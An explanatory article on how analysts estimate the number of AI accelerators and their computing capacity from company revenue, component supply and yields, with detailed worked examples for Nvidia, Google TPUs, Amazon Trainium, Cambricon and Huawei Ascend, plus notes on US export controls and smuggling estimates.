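# Estimating how many AI chips and open-weight models are in use when sales and downloads are not reported

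## What is being counted, and why is there no official count?

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built to do the enormous numbers of parallel multiplications and additions needed to train and run AI models. Examples include Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU and Huawei's Ascend 910C. A few companies design these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the leading ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps open data on AI hardware, estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that the five largest designers had shipped a total of roughly 20 million chips by late 2025.

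An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes the weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the file and run it. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek models. The owner of a closed model can count its users because it runs only where the owner allows, but the developer of an open-weight model can't count the people who use copies of the file.

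### Who holds which part of the count

Chip designers know how many units they have shipped, but they mostly publish revenue. Epoch AI built its *AI Chip Sales* database to convert such accounts into numbers of chips, because companies do not consistently disclose exact sales. Nvidia has come closest to doing so. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, excluding China, and 3 million chips of the next generation, Blackwell, by October 2025. Even Nvidia may not know where a given chip ends up, since much of its output goes to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, which sell the finished machines.

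Customs offices record only goods that cross a border, and they use broad tariff headings. A server with eight accelerators may be counted as one computer, and a chip that never leaves the country where it was assembled is not counted at all. Cloud companies, which rent out computing over a network, know who their customers are and how busy the machines are. But *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reports that none of the four major American cloud providers would say, when asked, what share of their computing serves firms headquartered in China. Model repositories, of which Hugging Face is the best known, log requests for files but not what recipients do with them.

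No public source combines these records. Invoices, customs declarations and rental contracts share no serial number that an outsider could look up, and most of these records are commercial secrets. No general law requires companies to publish them, and smugglers don't report their shipments. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made cloud companies identify their foreign customers, and ChinaTalk was still calling for it more than two years later.

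### Made, sold, owned, located, used

Published figures sometimes disagree only because they measure different things. An accelerator could be made by TSMC in Taiwan, sold by Nvidia, an American company, owned by a cloud company registered in Singapore, installed in a data centre in Malaysia, and used over the network by engineers in Beijing. Counts by place of manufacture, seller, owner, location and user could each correctly assign that chip to a different country.

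Unlike a count of chips sold, a count of chips made includes those still in a warehouse. In its sales figures, Epoch AI aims to count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, whether or not anybody has switched them on. Installation can take weeks or months. Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that have since worn out or been retired, but it thinks the resulting error is small because most of the chips are so new.

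Estimates also depend on whether chips are counted by owner, location or user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits a rented chip to the cloud company rather than the tenant, so OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the heaviest users of computing, appeared in early 2026 to own very little of it. It also leaves smuggled chips out of its figure for China. Epoch AI has a separate dataset on location, built from customs records. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. ChinaTalk's article puts China's access at more than an eighth of the world's capacity. The two figures use different evidence and cover different periods, but part of the gap arises because ChinaTalk includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, which Epoch AI counts in the country where they are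 located.

Models need similar distinctions. A download is one request for a file. A copy is a file that exists somewhere, a running installation is a copy loaded into memory and ready to answer, and use is the work that the installation does. These four can differ greatly. A company may download a model once and copy it to a thousand servers, while an automated test downloads the same file every hour and deletes it each time. The repository's counter would then show far more downloads from the test than from the company. One running installation may serve a hobbyist or, on a large cloud, millions of people. Models also differ from chips in that they can be copied without limit at almost no cost, whereas each chip can be in only one place and factory output caps the total.

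### Three kinds of channel

An authorised channel is a route that both the law and the supplier permit, such as Nvidia's sales of its H20 chip to Chinese customers in 2024 or a download of Qwen from Hugging Face under its licence. An unreported channel is also permitted but leaves no public count. Chinese firms renting chips in South-East Asian data centres were for years the main hardware example. The equivalent for models is a company copying a model across its own servers. An unauthorised channel breaks an export control, a licence or a platform's terms. One example is the smuggling of restricted Nvidia chips into China, which Epoch AI estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a unit explained below) up to the end of 2025. Another is the file-sharing in 2023 of the weights of the first Llama, which Meta had meant only for approved researchers.

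"Authorised" is clumsier than "sanctioned" but less ambiguous. A "sanctioned sale" could be one that a government has approved or one made to a company under sanctions. Both occur in this field, sometimes with the same buyer.

The channel that a chip belongs to also depends on the date, because the United States has changed its rules several times:

- October 2022: the US Commerce Department restricts exports to China of chips that combine high arithmetic speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 falls under the rule. Nvidia then designs the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links and much the same arithmetic.
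- October 2023: the department tightens the limits on arithmetic and brings in the A800 and H800. Nvidia designs the much slower H20, which first ships in February 2024.
- April 2025: the H20 now needs a licence, and sales stop. The government partly relaxes this later in the year.
- January 2026: the department starts to consider licences for the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, case by case. ChinaTalk's April estimate still left out the pending H200 orders, because nobody had confirmed them.
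- November 2026: a rule on rented chips takes effect. As ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains, suppliers now need a licence to ship chips to a data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of computing.

The last of these could improve the statistics as much as the controls. Rented chips make up about a fifth of China's computing supply in ChinaTalk's newer model, and licence applications would create the first record of these rentals, at least inside the government.

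### The H100-equivalent and what it misses

Adding up chips of different generations means little unless they have a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, or H100e:

H100e = (the chip's peak dense 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's peak dense 8-bit speed) × number of chips

"8-bit" refers to the size of the numbers in the calculation, and "dense" means the speed does not rely on skipping zeros. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many dense 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic because the major laboratories now use it widely. For chips that lack it, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed instead.

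An H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100 after conversion, because Nvidia's specifications list 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H20 and 1,979 trillion for the H100. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data to estimate China's legal purchases of Nvidia chips as follows.

| Chip | Period of legal sale | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 197,789 | 0.32 | 62,363 |
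| A800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,077 | 0.32 | 38,175 |
| H800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,423 | 1.00 | 116,423 |
| H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,352 | 0.15 | 223,658 |

These numbers are not accurate to the nearest chip; the last digits are left over from the arithmetic. The H20 accounts for 77% of the chips but only 51% of the H100e. That discount is roughly fair for training, but it is too harsh for running models because of the H20's memory.

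A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights from memory. With a single user, this reading takes much longer than the arithmetic, so it limits the speed. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes per second and the H100 reads 3.35. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes, so the H20 can generate at most about 57 tokens per second and the H100 about 48. The H20 is therefore about 1.2 times as fast at this job, even though it counts as 0.15 of an H100. In training, the chip uses each weight it reads on thousands of tokens at once, so arithmetic becomes the limit and the H20 is much slower.

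Serving many people at once makes the work somewhat more like training, because arithmetic speed matters more. On the same assumptions, and ignoring the memory that each conversation takes up, arithmetic speed becomes the limit at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. Long conversations have the opposite effect, since the chip must also read back everything it has stored about them. ChinaTalk calls the H20 "arguably more powerful" than the H100 for running models, but that depends on how many users the chip serves at once and how long their conversations are.

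The H200 is a clearer test because it has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. The two chips count equally in H100e, yet the H200 delivers up to 1.9 times the H100's output on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by the investment firm Wing VC.

Epoch AI responded to this flaw on 9 November 2026 with an Inference Performance Index (inference means running a model rather than training it). *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as their arithmetic. The index estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can handle at once when each request comes with 262,000 tokens of stored context and adds about 1,000 new ones, a workload the Russian hardware site iXBT describes in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла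 за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). On that measure, a GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, equals eight H200s, a much larger lead than it has in 8-bit arithmetic.

Estimates of the total stock of AI chips depend on the unit used. Li found that inference capacity grew 4.6× between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6× (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the world's capacity for agent work and 50% of its arithmetic capacity.

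The index does not account for the maturity of a chip's software, which matters a good deal for Huawei. When Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 produced about half the predicted output. Any single score also assumes one way of using the machine. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites tests by the industry consortium MLCommons in which Nvidia's Vera Rubin system produced 48,929 tokens per second with 1,536 simultaneous requests and 804 with five. H100e, by contrast, is based on a published specification that anyone can check, and most estimates of China's stock still use it. When H20s make up much of the total, such an estimate probably understates how many users China can serve.

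The closest thing to an official Chinese figure measures computing power rather than the number of chips, and it is unclear which kind of operation it counts. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's April article points to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which reportedly put the country's AI computing at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop here is a thousand trillion operations per second.) That is about 800,000 H100e if those are 8-bit operations, or about 1.6 million if they are 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half the speed.

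### Ranges and simulations

Nearly every figure in this field comes with a range. A 90% interval is a range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Epoch AI's intervals usually run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of its simulated results, with the median as the headline number. For most chips, the top of the interval is about twice the bottom.

The simulations use the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer draws each uncertain input at random, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. Huawei's Ascend 910B can illustrate this with two inputs, the number of chips and the speed of each. You et al. found that most analysts put 2024 output at 400,000 to 450,000, though the Financial Times put it at only 200,000, and that published 8-bit speeds run from 560 to 800 trillion operations per second. If, for illustration, every count between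 300,000 and 500,000 is equally likely, and so is every speed in the published range, the possible results run from 85,000 to 202,000 H100e. Few draws combine a low count with a low speed or a high count with a high speed, so 90% of the results fall between about 100,000 and 180,000, with a median near 136,000. The model in You et al. uses its own ranges and gives about 140,000 for the 910B. Adding the newer 910C brings Huawei's 2024 total to 180,000, with a 90% interval of 130,000 to 240,000.

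The narrowing depends on the errors being independent. ChinaTalk's 90% range for all of China's computing, 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, matches the sums of the low ends and the high ends of its four component ranges. That would be correct only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction, so the true 90% range on ChinaTalk's own assumptions should be narrower. Shared errors can also narrow the range when the estimate is a ratio. iXBT gives the 4.6-fold growth in inference capacity an interval of 4.2 to 5.1, much tighter than is usual for a chip count, presumably because a mistake that affects both years largely cancels.

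No simulation can supply evidence that the analyst lacks. When news broke of one alleged smuggling scheme, ChinaTalk added it to its model of smuggling in 2025, and the median estimate rose by 30%.

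## How are chip sales worked out from company accounts?

Dividing a chip designer's revenue by an average price gives an estimate of how many chips it sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the AI Chip Sales database describes how this works for Nvidia and AMD, and how Epoch AI adapts it for companies that publish less. For each chip model and period:

units sold = compute revenue × hardware share × the model's share of hardware revenue ÷ average price

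Nvidia regularly reports only the first of these four inputs.

### From revenue to chips at Nvidia

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue separately from its revenue from gaming cards and chips for cars. It splits the data-centre figure into compute and networking, which covers the cables and switches that join chips together. The estimate starts with compute revenue, which has made up 80–85% of data-centre revenue in recent years. Compute revenue includes some income from software and from Nvidia's own cloud service. That income was about $2 billion in 2024, out of roughly $100 billion, so Epoch AI treats 95–99% of compute revenue as hardware sales.

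The split between chip models comes mostly from what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls. They said, for instance, that Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and made up nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue the next quarter. China's share of sales helps estimate sales of the H20, which Nvidia made for that market. Epoch AI counts the H100 and H200 together because Nvidia never separated them, and it rounds minor products such as the L40 down to zero.

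Prices are the least reliable input. Nvidia may not have published a list price for a flagship AI product since a server in 2020, and large buyers negotiate discounts. CNBC reported in March 2024 that analysts put the H100's price at $25,000 to $40,000. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, put it at $20,000 to $23,000 that September, after a price cut. The H200 costs more because it has 61 gigabytes more memory. That adds about $1,000 to the production cost, and perhaps $4,000 to the price if Nvidia keeps its usual gross margin (the share of the price left after production costs) of about 75%.

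For Blackwell, the best evidence of the price per chip is the price of whole racks. A rack of 72 GB200 chips costs $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, depending on the source and the buyer. Part of that pays for networking, which Nvidia books separately, and part may go to other companies that assemble the rack. Epoch AI estimates $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, a range it widened in a way it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

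Complete servers cause a similar problem for the H100. One estimate puts the price of an eight-chip server 38% above that of the chips alone. But other companies assemble most of these servers, so Nvidia's average revenue per chip rises by much less than 38%. Epoch AI allows for this by widening its price ranges.

For example, Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of compute revenue in fiscal 2025, which ran from February 2024 to January 2025. If 97% of that was hardware, that comes to $99.2 billion. The H20 accounts for about 13% of this hardware revenue, or $12.9 billion, and Blackwell for $11 billion, which leaves $75.3 billion for the H100 and H200.

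| Chip | Revenue | Middle price | Units at middle price | Units across the price range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million | 2.35 to 3.01 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million | 0.86 to 1.29 million |
| Blackwell | $11.0 billion | $37,000 | 0.30 million | 0.26 to 0.33 million |

Around the middle price, each $1,000 added to the assumed price of an H100 or H200 lowers the year's count by roughly 95,000 chips. Epoch AI's simulation gives nearly the same result, with 2.67 million H100s and H200s for calendar 2024 in the January 2026 version of its table. Calendar 2024 starts about a month earlier than Nvidia's fiscal year.

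The H20 figure also agrees with analysts cited by Reuters in February 2025, who estimated that Nvidia had shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024 for over $12 billion. This isn't an independent check, because Epoch AI used the same report when choosing its H20 prices.

### The test against Nvidia's own figures

A better check is Nvidia's own count, to October 2025, of 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately. He put the revenue from the Hoppers at $100 billion. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers, which is 8% too many, and 2.54 million Blackwells, which is 15% too few.

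The sum of the two estimates is only 2% off Nvidia's total because one is too high and the other is too low. These errors cancel less well in computing capacity, where the model comes out about 7% low because a Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e.

The Hopper discrepancy starts with revenue, which Huang put at $100 billion. Epoch AI multiplies Nvidia's compute revenue by Hopper's estimated share and gets about $126 billion. At $30,000 a chip, that is 4.2 million chips, which Huang could have rounded to 4 million. At $25,000, the price his figures imply, it is about 5 million, which he would hardly have rounded to 4 million. He may have rounded the revenue too. Some of the difference could also be server parts, software or sales of the L40, which the model includes in Hopper revenue. The L40 probably explains little of it, since one analyst forecast L40 sales of only $2 billion to $3 billion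 for 2023.

Rounding can't explain the Blackwell gap, because 2.54 million chips contain about 5 million pieces of silicon, not 6 million. Epoch AI may have counted some Blackwell revenue as Hopper revenue, or it may have overestimated Blackwell prices. It assumes that every Blackwell chip was part of a GB200 or GB300 system, but Nvidia also sells somewhat cheaper versions outside those systems.

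Misplaced revenue could explain only part of the gap. Reassigning the roughly $9 billion attributed to the 300,000 surplus Hoppers would add about 220,000 Blackwells, or half the shortfall. For prices to explain the whole gap, Blackwells would have to average about $33,000 each instead of $39,000. That is the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the GB200, so a mixture of the two causes seems more likely.

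The Hopper result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI already knew Nvidia's figure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for January 2026 describes a bug that made its code use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which returned the total almost to where it had been. In its notes on the price ranges for those two years, Epoch AI also cites Huang's statement as a reason for setting them higher. A modeller who can adjust the price can usually get close to a known total. Epoch AI mentions no such adjustment for Blackwell, so the 15% error there is probably the better guide to the method's accuracy when Nvidia gives no count.

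The figures used in these estimates are also changing. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter to 25 October 2026, nearly as much as in the whole of fiscal 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, brought in almost $20 billion, which helps estimators divide revenue between chip models. But Nvidia plans to revise its prices in fiscal 2028 and hasn't said by how much or for which products. It has also signed $32 billion of agreements with smaller cloud companies, under which it can earn a share of their rental income. If Nvidia books that income as compute revenue, estimators who don't subtract it will overcount the chips sold.

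### Companies that reveal less

Like Nvidia, AMD sells its accelerators to outside customers, but it combines their revenue with that of its server processors in its accounts. AMD said the accelerators brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that they made up 25–40% of the combined revenue of $3.24 billion. The high end of that range is 1.6 times the low end, and uncertainty about prices makes the number of chips sold even less certain.

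Google has used most of its TPUs itself, so the number of TPUs can't be worked out from Google's sales. Epoch AI starts instead from the revenue of Broadcom, which does the detailed physical design, orders production from TSMC and sells the chips to Google. In fiscal 2024 Broadcom took in $12.2 billion for AI semiconductors. Its executives have said that custom accelerators make up 65–70% of its AI semiconductor revenue, which comes to between $8 billion and $8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer, disclosed payments to Broadcom of about $987 million because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Subtracting those payments leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

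Neither company publishes the price of a TPU. Epoch AI estimates what each one costs Broadcom by adding up the processor, memory, packaging and smaller parts, and then applies a margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

The TPU v7 costs an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make, and Broadcom's gross margin is probably between 50% and 65%. This gives a price of $9,800 to $14,700, with a median of $12,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the margin. A chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at 65%. Outside estimates of the v7's price run from $8,000 to $13,000.

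The estimates also depend on when Google switched from one TPU generation to the next, especially the estimates of computing capacity. In January 2026, after advice from experts, Epoch AI revised its model to assume faster switches and slightly lower margins for Broadcom. The estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but their estimated capacity rose by 36%, because newer generations made up more of the total.

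In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Venkat Somala and Josh You estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100 equivalents and double the previous quarter's capacity. But Google's share of Broadcom's revenue is becoming harder to isolate. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* gives AI semiconductor revenue of $16.7 billion for the company's third fiscal quarter of 2026, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has also started shipping OpenAI's first chip.

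Amazon designs its Trainium chips for its own data centres and doesn't regularly report figures for them. Epoch AI's first estimate, in January 2026, relied on two large sites that Amazon runs for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. Satellite data and Amazon's statements suggested that the two sites held about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. From this and other evidence, Epoch AI estimated a total of 2.5 million Trainium2s, and said in a note in its table that it was "relatively confident" the number was above 2 million.

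On 5 February 2026 Amazon said that 1.4 million chips had "landed". Epoch AI's estimate had been too high by a factor of 1.8, and it adopted Amazon's number in March. Epoch AI suggests a margin of about 10% on that number, because "landed" could mean delivered or already running, and Amazon may have been counting up to February rather than December.

The error probably lay in Epoch AI's estimate of the chips it couldn't observe. A later version of its calculation assumes that the two sites held 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2s and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2s, so the sites held 42–77% of the total. It estimates a total of 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. If the sites held a million, Amazon's disclosure implies that their share was above 70%, near the top of the 42–77% range. Known data centres can therefore give a good minimum, but estimating the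 total requires a guess about the chips elsewhere.

Cambricon, a Chinese designer much smaller than Huawei, publishes actual unit numbers. Its 2025 annual report gave production of 127,673 chips, up 409.84%, and sales of 117,436, up 201.57%. Dividing by one plus the growth rate recovers the figures for the year before:

2024 production = 127,673 ÷ 5.0984 ≈ 25,040

2024 sales = 117,436 ÷ 3.0157 ≈ 38,940

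Cambricon's main AI accelerator is the Siyuan 590, but it also sells small, cheap chips for use outside data centres. Epoch AI counts the 25,040 chips as Siyuan 590s and the remaining sales, about 13,900, as small chips. The small chips brought in 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 471 yuan each. At the same price, their 2025 revenue of 3.39 million yuan would mean about 7,200 were sold in 2025, leaving about 110,230 Siyuan 590s.

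The split between the two kinds of chip is less certain than the arithmetic, because the production total covers every product line and some of the 13,900 could be accelerators that Cambricon sold from stock. Two pieces of evidence favour Epoch AI's reading. ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s in 2024, or 80% of the estimated total, which is close to the 79.1% of revenue that came from Cambricon's largest customer, widely thought to be ByteDance. And if all 38,940 had been accelerators, their average price would have been about 30,000 yuan, roughly half the 2025 price. The problem is minor for 2025, when the small chips made up only 6% of sales. Cambricon's accelerators from that year add up to about 29,000 H100e.

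Huawei publishes nothing comparable, so Epoch AI takes its volumes from outside analysts.

### Do the counts fit the supply of parts?

A leading AI accelerator needs silicon from an advanced wafer, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips beside the processor, and a packaging process called CoWoS, in which TSMC joins the two. If the estimated chips would have used up more of these than the world could supply, the estimates must be too high. Epoch AI's AI Chip Components data makes this comparison for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for that dataset explains how it estimates the supply:

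- **Wafers:** TSMC's revenue from each manufacturing process, divided by the price of a wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, $8.01 billion at about $20,000 each makes 400,000 of the most advanced wafers. TSMC has about 90% of the market, so the world made about 445,000. SemiAnalysis put TSMC's own number slightly lower, at 385,000.
- **Packaging:** reports of TSMC's monthly CoWoS capacity, which rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. Steady growth between the two would give about 645,000 wafers for 2025.
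- **Memory:** a supplier's HBM revenue divided by its share of the market. Epoch AI checks the results against the memory maker Micron's figures for the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI estimates demand for packaging and memory by multiplying the number of chips by the amount each one needs. A chip sold in April probably went into packaging in February, so Epoch AI moves two thirds of this demand back to the previous quarter. It also adds chips that Nvidia and AMD have made but not yet sold. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, valued at production cost rather than selling price. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably meant for China. The revenue method leaves out such chips until Nvidia sells them.

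Epoch AI's *FAQ* puts the chance that the four designers' demand exceeded supply in 2025 at approximately 0% for packaging and around 5% for memory. So the chip counts are physically possible, but they could still be wrong. An undercount would also pass this test, as would an overcount small enough to fit within the spare supply. The test is also only partly independent, because its chip numbers come from the sales database it is meant to check.

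In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of the HBM supply went to none of the four designers, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory ahead of US export controls. But this remainder also includes unused capacity, other designers' purchases and errors in the model, so it doesn't directly measure the stockpile.

### Current totals and growth

Epoch AI's sales database counted more than 15 million H100e worldwide when it launched in January 2026, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI's later estimate for the end of 2025 is about 20 million H100e. This happens to be roughly the number of physical chips, because chips weaker than an H100 offset the stronger Blackwells.

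Epoch AI estimates that the total for mid-2025 was about 12 million H100e. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports 2.6-fold growth over the following year, which would bring the total to roughly 31 million by mid-2026. This figure leaves out chips from designers that Epoch AI doesn't track, including Meta, Microsoft and Intel. Epoch AI thinks these chips make up less than 10% of the world's capacity. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, but most of them were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's power.

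Growth in the capacity sold each quarter has slowed since 2023. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that this capacity had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown about 6× as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. An earlier estimate of 3.3× a year (90% interval 2.7× to 4.1×) included that surge because it covered the whole period from 2022. There are signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia's accounts up to July contained no Rubin sales.

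Not all of this capacity is in use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes a lag of several months between when Nvidia records a sale and when OpenAI can use the chips. If every chip took one quarter to install, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e would have been running at the end of 2025, or about 12 million if installation took two quarters.

### After the first buyer

Revenue figures cover only a chip's first sale. In separate data on ownership, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. The other 29% belongs to many owners who are harder to trace. In its latest quarter, Nvidia took in $47.5 billion from a single category of customers that covers AI clouds, industry and enterprise.

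This gap in the records has little effect on the world total. Nvidia recorded the sale of each smuggled chip to its first buyer, so the total already includes it, and adding an estimate of smuggling would count it twice. The gap matters more for national totals, because Nvidia's revenue is the same whether a reseller in Singapore installs a thousand H200s there or ships them to Shenzhen.

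## How is Chinese chip production estimated from parts and yields?

Huawei publishes no shipment figures for its Ascend accelerators, so analysts count the parts. Each chip needs one or more processor dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Ascend 910B has one die and four 16-gigabyte stacks, while the newer 910C has two dies and eight stacks. Whichever part runs out first limits the number of chips.

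### The calculation

Some of Huawei's dies came from a stockpile that TSMC made, and new ones come from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The die yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. The packaging yield is the share of chips that still work after assembly with their memory.

usable dies = stockpiled dies + (SMIC dies × die yield)

chips the dies allow = usable dies × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

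chips the memory allows = HBM stacks × packaging yield ÷ stacks per chip

Output is the smaller of the last two. As an example with invented numbers, suppose Huawei makes only 910Cs for a year. It has 600,000 TSMC dies and 5 million memory stacks, and SMIC makes another 3 million dies, many of them faulty.

| Die yield | Packaging yield | Chips the dies allow | Chips the memory allows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
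| 30% | 80% | 600,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 40% | 80% | 720,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 20% | 80% | 480,000 | 500,000 | 480,000 |
| 30% | 90% | 675,000 | 562,500 | 562,500 |

In the first row, memory limits output, so raising die yield by 10 points adds no chips. Lowering it by 10 points reduces output by only 20,000 chips, because dies then become the limit. With unlimited memory, each 10-point change in yield would change output by 120,000 chips.

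Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, published by SemiAnalysis, that Huawei had enough dies for 1.175 million chips in 2025 but would make only 805,000 because it lacked memory. For 2026, they thought Huawei would have enough dies for more than 5 million 910Cs but enough Chinese-made memory for at most 300,000.

### Dies from TSMC and SMIC

US export controls bar Chinese companies from having advanced AI chips made at TSMC. Huawei got around the controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. Patel and colleagues estimate that this gave Huawei a stockpile of more than 2.9 million dies.

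The TSMC stock would have been enough for every Ascend chip that Patel and colleagues think Huawei made in 2024 and 2025. They estimate roughly 600,000 910Bs and 700,000 910Cs, which would have required 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the chips failed in packaging. They believe that SMIC supplied some of the dies and that the TSMC stock would last until about the middle of 2026. Because the dies could have come from either company, even a correct total for Huawei's chips would reveal little about SMIC's output.

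Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ too. Patel and colleagues expected it to reach 45,000 advanced wafers a month for all customers by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports a plan to increase capacity fivefold to 100,000 over two years, which implies a starting point of only 20,000.

Yield depends heavily on the size of the die, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect:

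die yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × die area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those chips work, which is assumed, not measured, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. That density would give a yield of about 18% for the 910C's dies, which measure about 665 square millimetres, and 35% for the two dies in the Ascend 950, Huawei's 2026 chip, which measure about 400 square millimetres each.

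At those yields, a standard 300-millimetre wafer holds enough good dies for about nine 910Cs or 31 Ascend 950s, ignoring waste at the wafer's edges. A ten-point gain in yield also increases output proportionally more when yields are this low, since going from 18% to 28% raises the number of good dies by more than half, while going from 70% to 80% raises it by a seventh.

### The memory stockpile

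The United States announced controls on HBM exports on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China that December. They count 13 million stacks from all sources, including 11.4 million from Samsung.

Epoch AI uses that total to work out how much memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks and that 80% of chips survived packaging. It then subtracts what Huawei used in late 2024 and 2025, which it puts at 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs:

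Huawei's stacks = 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million

stacks used = (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million

910Cs still possible = 2.8 million × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 280,000

This remainder is very sensitive to the packaging yield. It falls to 150,000 chips at a 70% yield and rises to 410,000 at 90%. The number of chips already made is fixed in the calculation, so any error in the yield goes entirely into the estimate of chips still to be made. Changing Huawei's share of the stacks by 10 percentage points has the same effect.

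Some HBM also reached China after the controls. Patel and colleagues report that two distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, allegedly supplied it attached to non-functional chips. Epoch AI calculates the amount by treating the two companies' unusually high revenue as smuggling income and dividing it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. It estimates that the HBM smuggled in 2025 left enough in the stockpile for another 150,000 910Cs, but calls this estimate "highly speculative".

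### Why the totals for 2025 differ

Analysts' estimates of 910B output in 2024 mostly agree, except for a much lower figure from the Financial Times. Epoch AI settled on 400,000 for the 910B and 50,000 for the new 910C. SemiAnalysis was the only source for the 910C figure. Estimates for 2025, including one from the research firm Bernstein, differ much more.

| Source | 910B | 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
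| US Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 or fewer |
| Bloomberg | not given | about 300,000 | not given |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | about 200,000 | about 600,000 | about 800,000 |

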